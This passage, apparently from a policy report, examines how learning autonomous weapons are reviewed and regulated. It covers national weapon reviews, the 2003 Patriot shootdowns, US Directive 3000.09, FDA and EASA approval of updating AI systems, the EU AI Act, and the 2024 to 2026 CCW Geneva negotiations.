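Ukraine has gone furthest, letting its units buy directly from an online market run by Brave1, a state technology programme, which lists more than 1,000 products. Each product reportedly has to pass a legal and ethical review first, but Goussac and Boulanin found few public details of how that works. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not plan to propose rules for AI in defence, because it wants innovation to stay fast. In April 2026 the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv. They discussed how reviews can stay effective when systems are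 continually updated, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development, Acquisition, Deployment* (2026), a notice from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme.

Britain now aims to field a minimum version of new equipment quickly and improve it in service. In November 2025 its defence ministry launched a trial platform that measures AI models against standard benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A platform like this could run identical tests on every update, which would help legal reviewers a great deal, although the scores would not establish that a weapon is lawful. The United States has demanding test requirements for autonomous weapons, but Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how officials apply its rules on responsible AI when they shorten procurement from several years to 18 to 24 months.

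Governments have become somewhat more willing to compare their review methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland and Liivoja, 2025) describes a March 2025 meeting in Geneva, the third in a series, where officials voluntarily presented their national procedures. Governments can compare procedures more easily than results, because a test report would show an enemy where the weapon fails.

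### Whether a state can be trusted to review its own weapons

Some governments see better national reviews as a basis for addressing concerns about autonomous weapons. One advantage is that the duty to conduct them already exists. SIPRI called it "the only binding mechanism the international community has" for making states assess new weapons of this kind. A national reviewer can also examine training data, source code and failed tests that no government would show to foreign inspectors. Sanders and Copeland argue that a properly conducted review can stop an inherently unlawful weapon, or restrict one that cannot reliably comply with the law in every setting. They concede that few states have much experience with reviews and that there are no standard methods.

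The campaign group Article 36 (2016) welcomed efforts to improve reviews but argued that reviews are not enough for autonomous weapons. One reason for doubt is that the reviewer usually works for the buyer. An army that is losing ground will be tempted to accept 140 tests when 3,000 are needed, and secrecy will keep outsiders from noticing. Many states do not test at all. Boulanin suggests that some importers trust the country that made the weapon to have checked it. This is risky for a weapon that learns, because the exporter may have tested it on different terrain and among different civilian vehicles.

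Independent reviewers and better funding could reduce these problems but would not help with disagreement about the standard. Article 36 sets no failure rate, so two states that drew opposite conclusions from the same test results would both have complied with it. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes, but rejects reviews as a substitute for a treaty.

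On this point the ICRC is right. Reviews are still indispensable, because a treaty is no substitute for having a reviewer examine version 14 of a particular recogniser. If states also agreed by treaty to use such weapons only where no civilians are present, the reviewer would have far fewer conditions to test.

States could improve legal reviews without a treaty. Article 36 suggests publishing some results, involving independent bodies in enforcement, and making clear which politicians answer for a review's outcome. Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. This would tell an enemy roughly how reliable the weapons are, but not how to fool them. Publication would at least show where governments disagree, and they could do it now, whereas the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)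 in Geneva leaves even provisionally agreed wording open until states agree on everything.

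## The United States directive on autonomous weapons

The United States regulates autonomous weapons mainly through Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that its Department of Defense adopted in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive's stated aim is to reduce failures that lead weapons to attack unintended targets. Weapons that don't use machine learning can also fail this way, as when Patriot air-defence batteries, which followed hand-written rules, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

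### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its computers classify each object. Operators see the classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery also sends coded signals to aircraft, and a friendly aircraft should send back the correct reply. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both men on board. Two days later a battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not fire, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. The F-16 bombed a radar in response, Fox News reports. About a week after that, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

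US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty IFF transponder. According to Aviation Week, the command found that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the system had classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The second was probably the Tornado, because the batteries had a self-defence role only against anti-radiation missiles.

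The board identified three weaknesses. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone". The batteries also ran largely on automatic, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software.

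Trusting the software makes sense under heavy missile attack, when a crew has very little time. But in 30 days Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Army had prepared the software and its crews for heavy missile attack, then used them in a war with few missiles and many coalition aircraft. If Patriot had been a trained model, engineers would have called this mismatch distribution shift.

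Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. If each sortie is an independent trial, the 3/n rule implies that testers would need about 60,000 sorties without a mistake to show that the rate was lower than that, which is more than the coalition flew in those 30 days. No realistic test programme would have measured the danger. But exercises had revealed the bad IFF, and the department could have repaired it.

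Even though the software was readable, the board often lacked the data to establish exact causes. An engineer can look up the rule that labels an object a ballistic missile, but can't tell why a navy jet satisfied it without a record of what the radar measured. If the system had used a trained classifier, investigators would have lacked the same data and would also have had no rule to look up.

The board still judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, since it intercepted at least eight of the nine and probably all of them. It recommended repairing the IFF system and connecting batteries better to the rest of the air defence. It also recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

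### Human judgment and senior review

The directive first appeared in November 2012. Its list of possible causes of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications. All three could describe the Patriot incidents. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the 2023 text the first major update. The revision added ethical principles for AI, as well as a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

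The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. It classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. Choosing only a type of target does not meet this condition, so a drone sent to destroy any T-72 tanks it finds is autonomous.

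The central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each strike. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target, then letting the weapon select individual targets. The directive does not define "appropriate", so what it requires in practice depends on the officials who apply it.

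Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, from the same officials except that the under secretary in charge of acquisition replaces the one in charge of research. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or will stop or get input from an operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

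Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The most important exemption covers weapons that select and engage objects, not people, to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises and can intervene. A Patriot battery guarding an air base against missiles seems to qualify. The exemption is reasonable, since such weapons have a narrow task and have been in service for decades. But a weapon of roughly this kind, with people operating it, caused the only deaths described in this section. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing and training requirements, which mattered more for Patriot than the senior review.

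The directive requires testers to show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Testing against stationary targets that look like the training pictures is not enough, because an enemy will use decoys, jamming and camouflage. The directive also requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and technology and data that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. One of the under secretaries oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, the sort of figures that legal reviewers lack, but the directive itself contains no such thresholds and no failure rate.

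### What happens when the software changes

The directive deals with change in more detail than Article 36 does. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Change | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any change after initial operational testing | Tests that critical safety features still work | Developers retrain a recogniser on tanks covered in tyres |
| A new or revised "operating state" | Extra tests of behaviour in that state | Engineers add a mode for searching at night |
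| A change in the surroundings or the incoming data | Monitoring, to decide whether more tests are needed | The first snow falls |
| A substantial difference in algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures that the earlier approval does not cover | A new senior review before development and another before fielding | An army moves a drone from the desert to a city |

Under the last row, a weapon can need a new review because the enemy has adopted a new disguise, even if nobody has changed the code. This is the right approach for learning systems, including frozen ones.

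The tests after each update may miss important changes. They concern "critical safety features", which clearly include the switch that deactivates the weapon and the limits on where it may go, but it is less clear whether they include the recogniser's ability to tell a tank from a lorry. The directive also defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which suits software with modes such as search, track and attack. Retraining may leave all three modes intact while making the most important change, to what the drone attacks. Unless officials count the model's parameters as part of its state, the requirement for extra tests could miss that change.

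This caution is in some tension with another requirement. Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data to correct bad behaviour. This is sensible, and Ukraine's experience suggests that armies will want rapid updates anyway. But when updates come faster, each one gets fewer tests.

The directive has no rule about systems that learn while in use. Read literally, it comes close to forbidding them, because every change to the parameters would need testing. A drone that updated itself twice a minute would go through 240 versions on a two-hour flight. But an official who wanted the drone could argue that the approved algorithm is the learning procedure, which is supposed to change the parameters, so the algorithm itself has not changed and needs no new test. The department could resolve this ambiguity by adding one sentence to the directive.

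### Waivers and other gaps

The directive does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. A weapon that seeks out and attacks people, or one that keeps learning while it operates over a city, is allowed if senior officials approve it. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need. Testing is still required under a waiver, but the officials who would have checked that it was adequate are no longer involved. The waiver is most likely to matter in wartime, when needs are urgent and the weapons are in use.

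The directive also excludes mines, cyber weapons and anything that is not a weapon system, including the language models that military staffs use for planning. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The organisation and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic asked the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. Outsiders currently have little way to judge how strict the reviews are.

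### The directive at the end of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security. It ordered what *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) calls a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI. The department had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and must review it every year after that, according to Small Wars Journal. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September.

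No revised text appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force, although the department might have finished a new one without releasing it. A revision would not necessarily be looser. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, the memorandum also calls for AI to be reliable and controllable, and it holds commanders personally accountable. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, expected a looser directive. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

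The department's other decisions give this worry some support. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the department's AI strategy of January 2026 and two other memoranda as a "wartime-speed" agenda. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the strategy as saying "This transformation is a race" and adds that Hegseth wants to dismantle barriers to innovation. A requirement for two rounds of senior approval is plainly a barrier. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that officials are already working to short deadlines to set it up.

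Cuts to the department's test office may do more damage than a change to the directive's wording. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut the office's staff by about half. The department's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the directive, the office develops standards for realistic testing, approves the test plans of major programmes, and directs the retesting of weapons whose software has changed. The armed services would still have to test their own weapons, but they are also the ones who want them. If the office has too few people to ask for retests, a learning weapon could comply with the directive and still be used in combat after changes that hardly anyone has examined.

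Congress may put parts of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into statute. The draft would make "human judgment" more specific by requiring that weapons let operators supervise and intervene, and that they have a fail-safe that returns them to manual control. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record would have been useful after the first Patriot shootdown, which happened about 11 days before the second.

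Another clause would require records of the data and "logic" behind each target selection. Engineers can supply both for a rule-based weapon. For a neural network, they can store the image, the software version and the score, which would let investigators rerun the decision, but they may not be able to record any logic that a person could follow.

The committee does not oppose these weapons. Its draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two Democrats. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October. The two chambers therefore still had to agree on a final text. Until they do, both the current defence secretary and the next can freely rewrite the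 directive.

### The American case against a treaty

American governments of both parties have opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They argue mainly that existing law is enough, and that better national reviews would do more good than new rules.

The directive is awkward evidence for this position because it contains requirements that IHL does not expressly impose, such as testing weapons against an enemy who adapts and repeating a review when the algorithms change. The department presumably wrote them because the general law gave its engineers and commanders too little guidance. Engineers in other countries need the same guidance.

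Defenders of the American position can argue that the directive shows national policy works well, because a department can revise a policy in months, while a treaty takes years to negotiate and is hard to amend. This is a real advantage when software changes weekly. But a single memorandum reopened the directive in June 2026, and no other state can rely on a policy that is so easy to change.

American diplomats have also argued that the technology is too immature to regulate, since nobody knows what it will be able to do and a ban might rest on definitions that soon become outdated. This argument was more persuasive in 2014, when the Geneva discussions began, than after reports of Russian drones choosing their own targets. Weapons that learn in use are still immature, but that is a reason to keep them out of service for now, and a treaty could let states revisit the question later. The ICRC's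 effects-based approach also avoids much of the problem with definitions.

The humanitarian argument for autonomy is better. In a paper submitted in Geneva in 2018, the United States listed ways autonomy could protect civilians. Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves, software can help commanders notice civilians, and automated defences can stop incoming rockets, which gives soldiers less reason to fire back in haste. Patriot's record against nine ballistic missiles in 2003 also supports the argument, since none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

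Most of these uses could continue under current treaty proposals, because self-destruct timers and rocket defences do not need unpredictable software. The ICRC's condition that no civilians be present might still be a problem for missile defences, which are most valuable over a city, where airliners may be flying. A treaty would need an exception for such defences or a careful definition of the area it covers. For weapons that search for targets, the argument depends on evidence about their accuracy, which is mixed.

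Finally, defenders argue that rivals will not stop. If China and Russia build weapons that learn while the United States holds back, American soldiers could face faster opponents, and a treaty would restrain only the states that complied with it. It is also unclear whether anyone could check compliance. But some of what a treaty would require is in an army's own interest. Patriot's errors killed three allied aircrew, and a weapon whose behaviour its users cannot foresee endangers everyone near it, including the troops who launched it. The United States has required testing and senior review since 2012 without waiting for China to do the same.

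This reply works for testing and predictability but much less well for limits on targets, which an enemy could exploit by driving pickup trucks. Competition can also make commanders accept more friendly fire to gain speed. The fear of rivals is therefore a serious objection to restrictions that put a military at a disadvantage, and better drafting cannot remove it.

### The Political Declaration on military AI

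The United States has offered other countries a voluntary alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It presented the first version in The Hague in February 2023, weeks after revising the directive, and the final version that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia.

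Much of the declaration reads like a shorter version of the directive. Endorsing states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel to avoid automation bias, and be able to deactivate systems that misbehave. Unlike the directive, it covers military AI generally, including decision-support software.

It is also more explicit about learning. Under it, states should ensure, for example by monitoring, that self-learning or continuously updating systems have not lost critical safety features. This allows systems to learn during use under state oversight, which is weaker than requiring a test before use.

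The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors or penalties. An early draft called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. The declaration is useful mostly because it gives governments without a policy a place to start and lets officials from 58 countries compare methods.

The US-written declaration's continuing influence is doubtful. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, but in February 2026 it declined to sign a separate non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. A voluntary text depends heavily on the example of the country that wrote it. If the revised directive turns out to be weaker than the US-written declaration, other governments will have little reason to follow the declaration's stricter terms.

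## How civilian regulators approve systems that learn

Hospitals and aircraft makers also want software that learned its behaviour from data, so civilian regulators have had to decide on what terms to allow it. Their rules are a good test of the claim that learning systems cannot be regulated. Regulators approve frozen models, have begun to approve planned updates, and mostly keep systems that continue to learn during use off the market.

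### Changes that a company declares in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including diagnostic software. A company that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again. That requirement suits a scalpel, which rarely changes, better than a model that developers could improve every few months. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA approves the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without applying again.

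FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of each intended change and of how the changed device should perform;
- a protocol for making the changes, covering data, retraining, tests, pass marks and the release of updates;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will limit the risks.

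The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. It is not binding, but a company that departs from an approved plan can face seizure of its product or a court injunction.

Every change must keep the device within its intended use. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker may retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided it still catches almost as many emergencies. If the retrained model can predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new authorisation to offer that ability. In another example, a company makes a change that its plan allows, but must go back to the regulator solely because it had to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one it had promised.

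The FDA will consider plans that let software change itself automatically while in use, taking into account each device's risks, and it suggests that companies set "boundaries or guardrails" for such changes. A plan must also state whether all copies of a device will change together or each will adapt to its own hospital. Devices that adapt separately are the civilian equivalent of 500 drones that learn separately.

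### Fibresolve and its first update

Fibresolve, a program made by Imvaria, examines lung scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It reports either "suggestive" or "inconclusive". FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes a test on 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The program flagged 41 per cent of those 83 and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of the others. A panel of five experts, who saw the scans and medical charts but no biopsy results, flagged 13 per cent of the patients with the disease and 4 per cent of those without it.

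The FDA objected to Imvaria's definition of success. The company had compared the program's detection rate with that of the cautious panel, but had compared its false alarms with a fixed limit of 20 per cent. A lower threshold finds more cases but also raises more false alarms, so using these two standards favoured the program in both comparisons. The scans were also old, dating from 2005 to 2018. The agency still authorised Fibresolve in 2024, citing a "small probable benefit". It required Imvaria to conduct a further study on modern scans and to instruct doctors, in the labelling, to weigh the result alongside other evidence.

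The change plan came later, and the version that FDA (2025) cleared that November allows Imvaria to change the model's design, add training data and add inputs such as the patient's age. After each change, the company must show statistically that the new version performs no worse than the old one.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, report on the first update. The team includes Imvaria's chief executive. The new version adds a second model that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on the old version when any of these is missing. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients. These counts follow from the published percentages:

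| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, correctly flagged (of 83) | 34 | 37 |
| Other patients, wrongly flagged (of 217) | 29 | 26 |

The versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them, which could be luck. But the plan required the company only to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more in the detection rate, not to show an improvement. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the company met the requirement comfortably.

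The plan let Imvaria update its program without another review. The update seems harmless, but the company tested it on the old scans that the FDA had already criticised, so the result gives little evidence of how the program performs on images from modern scanners. Using the same scans to test many later versions would weaken the test further.

A ten-point margin would be far too wide for a weapon. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks 0.1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it encounters. An update that raised this to 10 per cent would stay within the margin, though the drone would wrongly attack civilian vehicles a hundred times as often. A military plan would need a margin set relative to the existing error rate, and far more than 300 test cases to check that an update stayed within it.

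*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found change plans documented for only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) write in *AEGIS* that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026, and that devices on the market are generally locked, meaning they no longer learn. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, published in April 2026, reported that none of the authorised devices used generative AI, which includes language models. The FDA therefore has much more experience with software that picks from a short list of answers than with the language models that military staffs now consult.

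### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators traditionally approve software by checking that engineers wrote down what it must do and built it to match. That method does not work for a trained model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a replacement called learning assurance, which examines how developers defined the task, gathered the data, and trained and tested the model.

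*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) identifies the declared operating domain as central to the method. Developers first describe the conditions in which the whole system will operate, then the narrower conditions for the trained component. One of the worked examples in EASA's concept paper of March 2024 is a camera system that guides pilots to a runway. Its developers might declare a range of distances, approach angles, light and weather. They must then show that their data are correct and represent the whole range. If they have no images of snowy runways at dusk, they can either collect some or exclude snow at dusk from the domain, which means pilots would land without the aid in those conditions.

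Writing the declaration is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole aircraft into requirements for the model. Legal reviewers of weapons have the same problem.

EASA also distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Engineers and accident investigators need enough information to reconstruct why a system failed. Pilots need an explanation they can use during flight, in time to act. The distinction would be useful for weapons too, because a record detailed enough for an investigator may not help an operator who has only seconds to decide.

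The concept paper acknowledges that people may be unable to fully understand how a model behaves, and it includes separate measures to reduce the remaining risk. Strict approval rules can also change what engineers choose to build. The paper notes that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards software built on explicit knowledge.

EASA's guidance covers models that developers freeze before approval, not models that keep learning in use. Its proposed rules of 2025 are also limited to supervised and unsupervised learning (the latter finds patterns in unlabelled data), with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, like the AlphaDogfight champion, would therefore fall outside the proposed rules even if its developers froze it. Waller's *EASA Artificial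 Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that the current phase of EASA's work runs until 2027, and nothing published so far appears to open civil aviation to learning in use.

### The EU AI Act and its military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the FDA's guidance and EASA's concept paper. Once the relevant duties take effect, providers of high-risk systems, such as many medical devices, will have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" will require a new assessment, but Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment. The exemption expressly covers systems that continue to learn after they go on sale.

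*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider might write "retraining to improve accuracy" and consider almost any new version covered. Afdideh and colleagues add that no EU instrument yet offers an equivalent of the FDA's plan.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs become later training data. A drone that learns from its own strikes, for example, might destroy a farmer's lorry, record it as an enemy vehicle, and become more likely to attack similar lorries. As these mistakes multiplied, the drone's records would show a rising number of successes. A rule for weapons should require someone to confirm independently what the weapon hit before the recording enters any training set.

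The Act imposes no such duty for weapons, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A product that a company sells for both civilian and military use remains covered, but an army does not take on the Act's duties by using it. According to the preamble, national security is the responsibility of member states, and public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in military operations. These reasons concern who should regulate and do not show that military learning systems are impossible to regulate. However, the exclusion leaves these systems to international law, which has no detailed rules on them.

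China's medical regulator is stricter than the FDA about learning during use. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the regulator does not allow devices to learn once they are in use, and a model must always give the same result for the same input. It normally treats any change to the algorithm as a major change that needs a new submission, so Imvaria's update would probably have needed one in China. Retraining on new data counts as major if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance. This criterion is flawed because even a large difference may not be statistically significant when there are few test cases.

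The civilian record therefore shows that some learning systems can be regulated. It offers much less support for approving a weapon that learns in use, because regulators have little experience of allowing civilian systems to do so.

### A change plan for a drone

An army could borrow the change plan almost unchanged. For a drone that searches for tanks, the plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
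|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on new images of tanks already on the target list; a new camera that meets a stated minimum quality |
| Changes that need a new review | A new type of target; a new region; any learning during flight |
| Tests | Recorded images of civilian vehicles that the developers have never seen, with a separate limit for each type of vehicle |
| Release | The same version for every unit, with a note of what changed |
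| Failure | Return to the previous version, or stop using the drone if that version is failing too |

The last row matters because both versions can fail at once. Afdideh and colleagues built a system that decides separately whether to release a new medical model and whether the current one is still safe. When they fed it badly corrupted data, it rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the current one. A hospital can then switch the software off and rely on its doctors, but an army under attack will be tempted to keep flying its drone. The army should therefore decide beforehand what would ground the drone.

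A declared operating domain would also work for military systems. A simple program can enforce some of its limits, such as location and time of day. If an enemy discovers that a drone may operate only in daylight, it will move its tanks at night. The army will lose some targets, but this does not endanger civilians. Disguises that work inside the domain are more dangerous, because they fool the drone under conditions in which it was approved as reliable.

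Incident reporting is worth copying, but Afdideh and colleagues explain that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because no single event triggers a report. Armies would need to count labeling errors as well as wrongful deaths. They could also monitor incoming images for change. In the same team's experiment with hospital records, a statistical test using batches of at least 500 patients detected a move to a different hospital every time, without false alarms, but it was much less reliable with batches of 25. A brigade that pools its recordings each night might collect enough images for such a test.

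### Differences that better rules cannot remove

The FDA accepted a program that misses more than half of the cases it looks for and wrongly flags about one in eight other patients. It accepted these error rates because specialists discuss each patient before treatment begins. EASA's concept paper also covers software that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. Both are better precedents for decision-support systems than for autonomous weapons. Under the FDA's reasoning, a weapon that strikes without further human intervention would have to perform far better, since nobody reviews its output before it takes effect.

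Unlike an enemy, disease and weather also do not adapt to the approval process. The FDA asks for a short list of specific changes, which is realistic when developers know roughly what they will want to improve. An army cannot list the disguises its enemy will use next month. It can approve a category of changes in advance, such as retraining on disguised tanks, but approval guarantees less as the category gets broader.

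Armies often lack test data with confirmed correct answers. Surgeons had taken tissue from 284 of the 300 Fibresolve patients, so the company had good evidence of the correct answers, but after a strike behind enemy lines, often nobody can establish what the drone hit. The shortage is less severe for civilian objects because an army can photograph buses, tractors and lorries in peacetime. Those are the images it most needs for protecting civilians, although lorries full of fleeing families in a damaged town will look different.

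Secrecy need not prevent a regulator from reviewing military systems. Imvaria keeps the full design and training procedure of its new version confidential, and the FDA's rules protect trade secrets. A military regulator could employ inspectors with security clearance. Secrecy would be a greater obstacle to outside criticism. Anyone can read the FDA's objections to Imvaria's study, but an equivalent document about a drone would probably stay classified.

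The remaining issue is independence. The FDA does not sell Fibresolve or depend on it, and it noticed that the company had chosen comparisons that flattered its product. A defence ministry could flatter a drone in the same way, by comparing its detection rate with that of exhausted pilots and its false alarms with a lenient fixed limit. Reviewers inside the ministry would have less reason than the FDA to object. A legislature could give a body outside the ministry the power to withhold approval, which Sweden's independent reviewers lack. A government at war might still overrule that body, but it would have to take responsibility for the decision.

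## The Geneva text on autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

A national regulator can withhold approval only from its own country's weapons, so rules for many armies need an agreement between states. The parties to the CCW have discussed such an agreement on autonomous weapons since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on a set of "elements" that a treaty could contain, some of which directly concern learning. In November they put off deciding whether those elements should ever become binding.

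### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be another protocol, and each state could choose whether to join it. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the parties called for informal meetings of experts. In 2023 they asked the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Because this wording leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty, governments that want one and governments that oppose one can work on the same text. The group met for 30 formal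 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks.

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) takes a two-tier approach. It would ban autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that nobody could use lawfully. It would restrict other autonomous weapons, and it lists ways to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on types of target, duration, area and number of strikes.

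### Effects that nobody can anticipate

For weapons that learn, the most important ban in the December draft covers any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The ban doesn't mention learning, so it could cover a crude device with no trained software but not a weapon whose trained recognition software has been well tested.

A user has to be able to both anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. A drone that carries one small warhead and can fly for ten minutes has limited effects, because it can destroy at most one vehicle. But its user hasn't anticipated those effects if they can't predict whether the vehicle will be a tank or a bus.

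The ban also depends on "the circumstances of their use", so the same drone could be lawful over open sea but unlawful over a town. That suits learning systems, whose error rates vary with their surroundings. It also leaves a great deal to the commander's judgment at the time, since the draft sets no numerical threshold for "anticipated".

Under a companion rule in the December draft, states were not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September 2026, the day before the group's last meeting. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, he said that some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, and that "should" might weaken duties states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the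 deletion. Armenia would also have liked the text to cover transfers, because buyers can divert weapons to other users.

The deletion matters for learning weapons because a ban on use takes effect only when a commander is about to launch. By then an army has bought the weapon and trained crews on it, and may have come to depend on it.

### Mission parameters and learning in use

Only one clause in the December draft mentions machine learning. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters unless there is "human intervention". The clause expressly covers changes that result from "real-time machine learning", which means learning while the weapon is in use.

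The draft does not define "mission parameters", but they are presumably the limits that a commander sets before launch, such as what to attack, where and for how long. They differ from a model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Learning during use always changes the model's parameters, but the clause applies only if it also changes the mission parameters.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy up to four tanks in a certain valley within two hours. The drone's recogniser keeps learning, and after half an hour it starts to accept tracked excavators as tanks. On a narrow reading of the clause, the mission parameters haven't changed, because the limits on strikes, area and time are the same and the target setting is still "tank". On a broad reading, the target setting means whatever the software will actually attack, so the drone has changed it. The broad reading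 makes much more sense of the clause, since the words about machine learning would have very little effect under the narrow one. But a government that wanted such a drone would argue for the narrow reading. States could settle the matter by forbidding a weapon to change how it identifies or selects targets during a mission.

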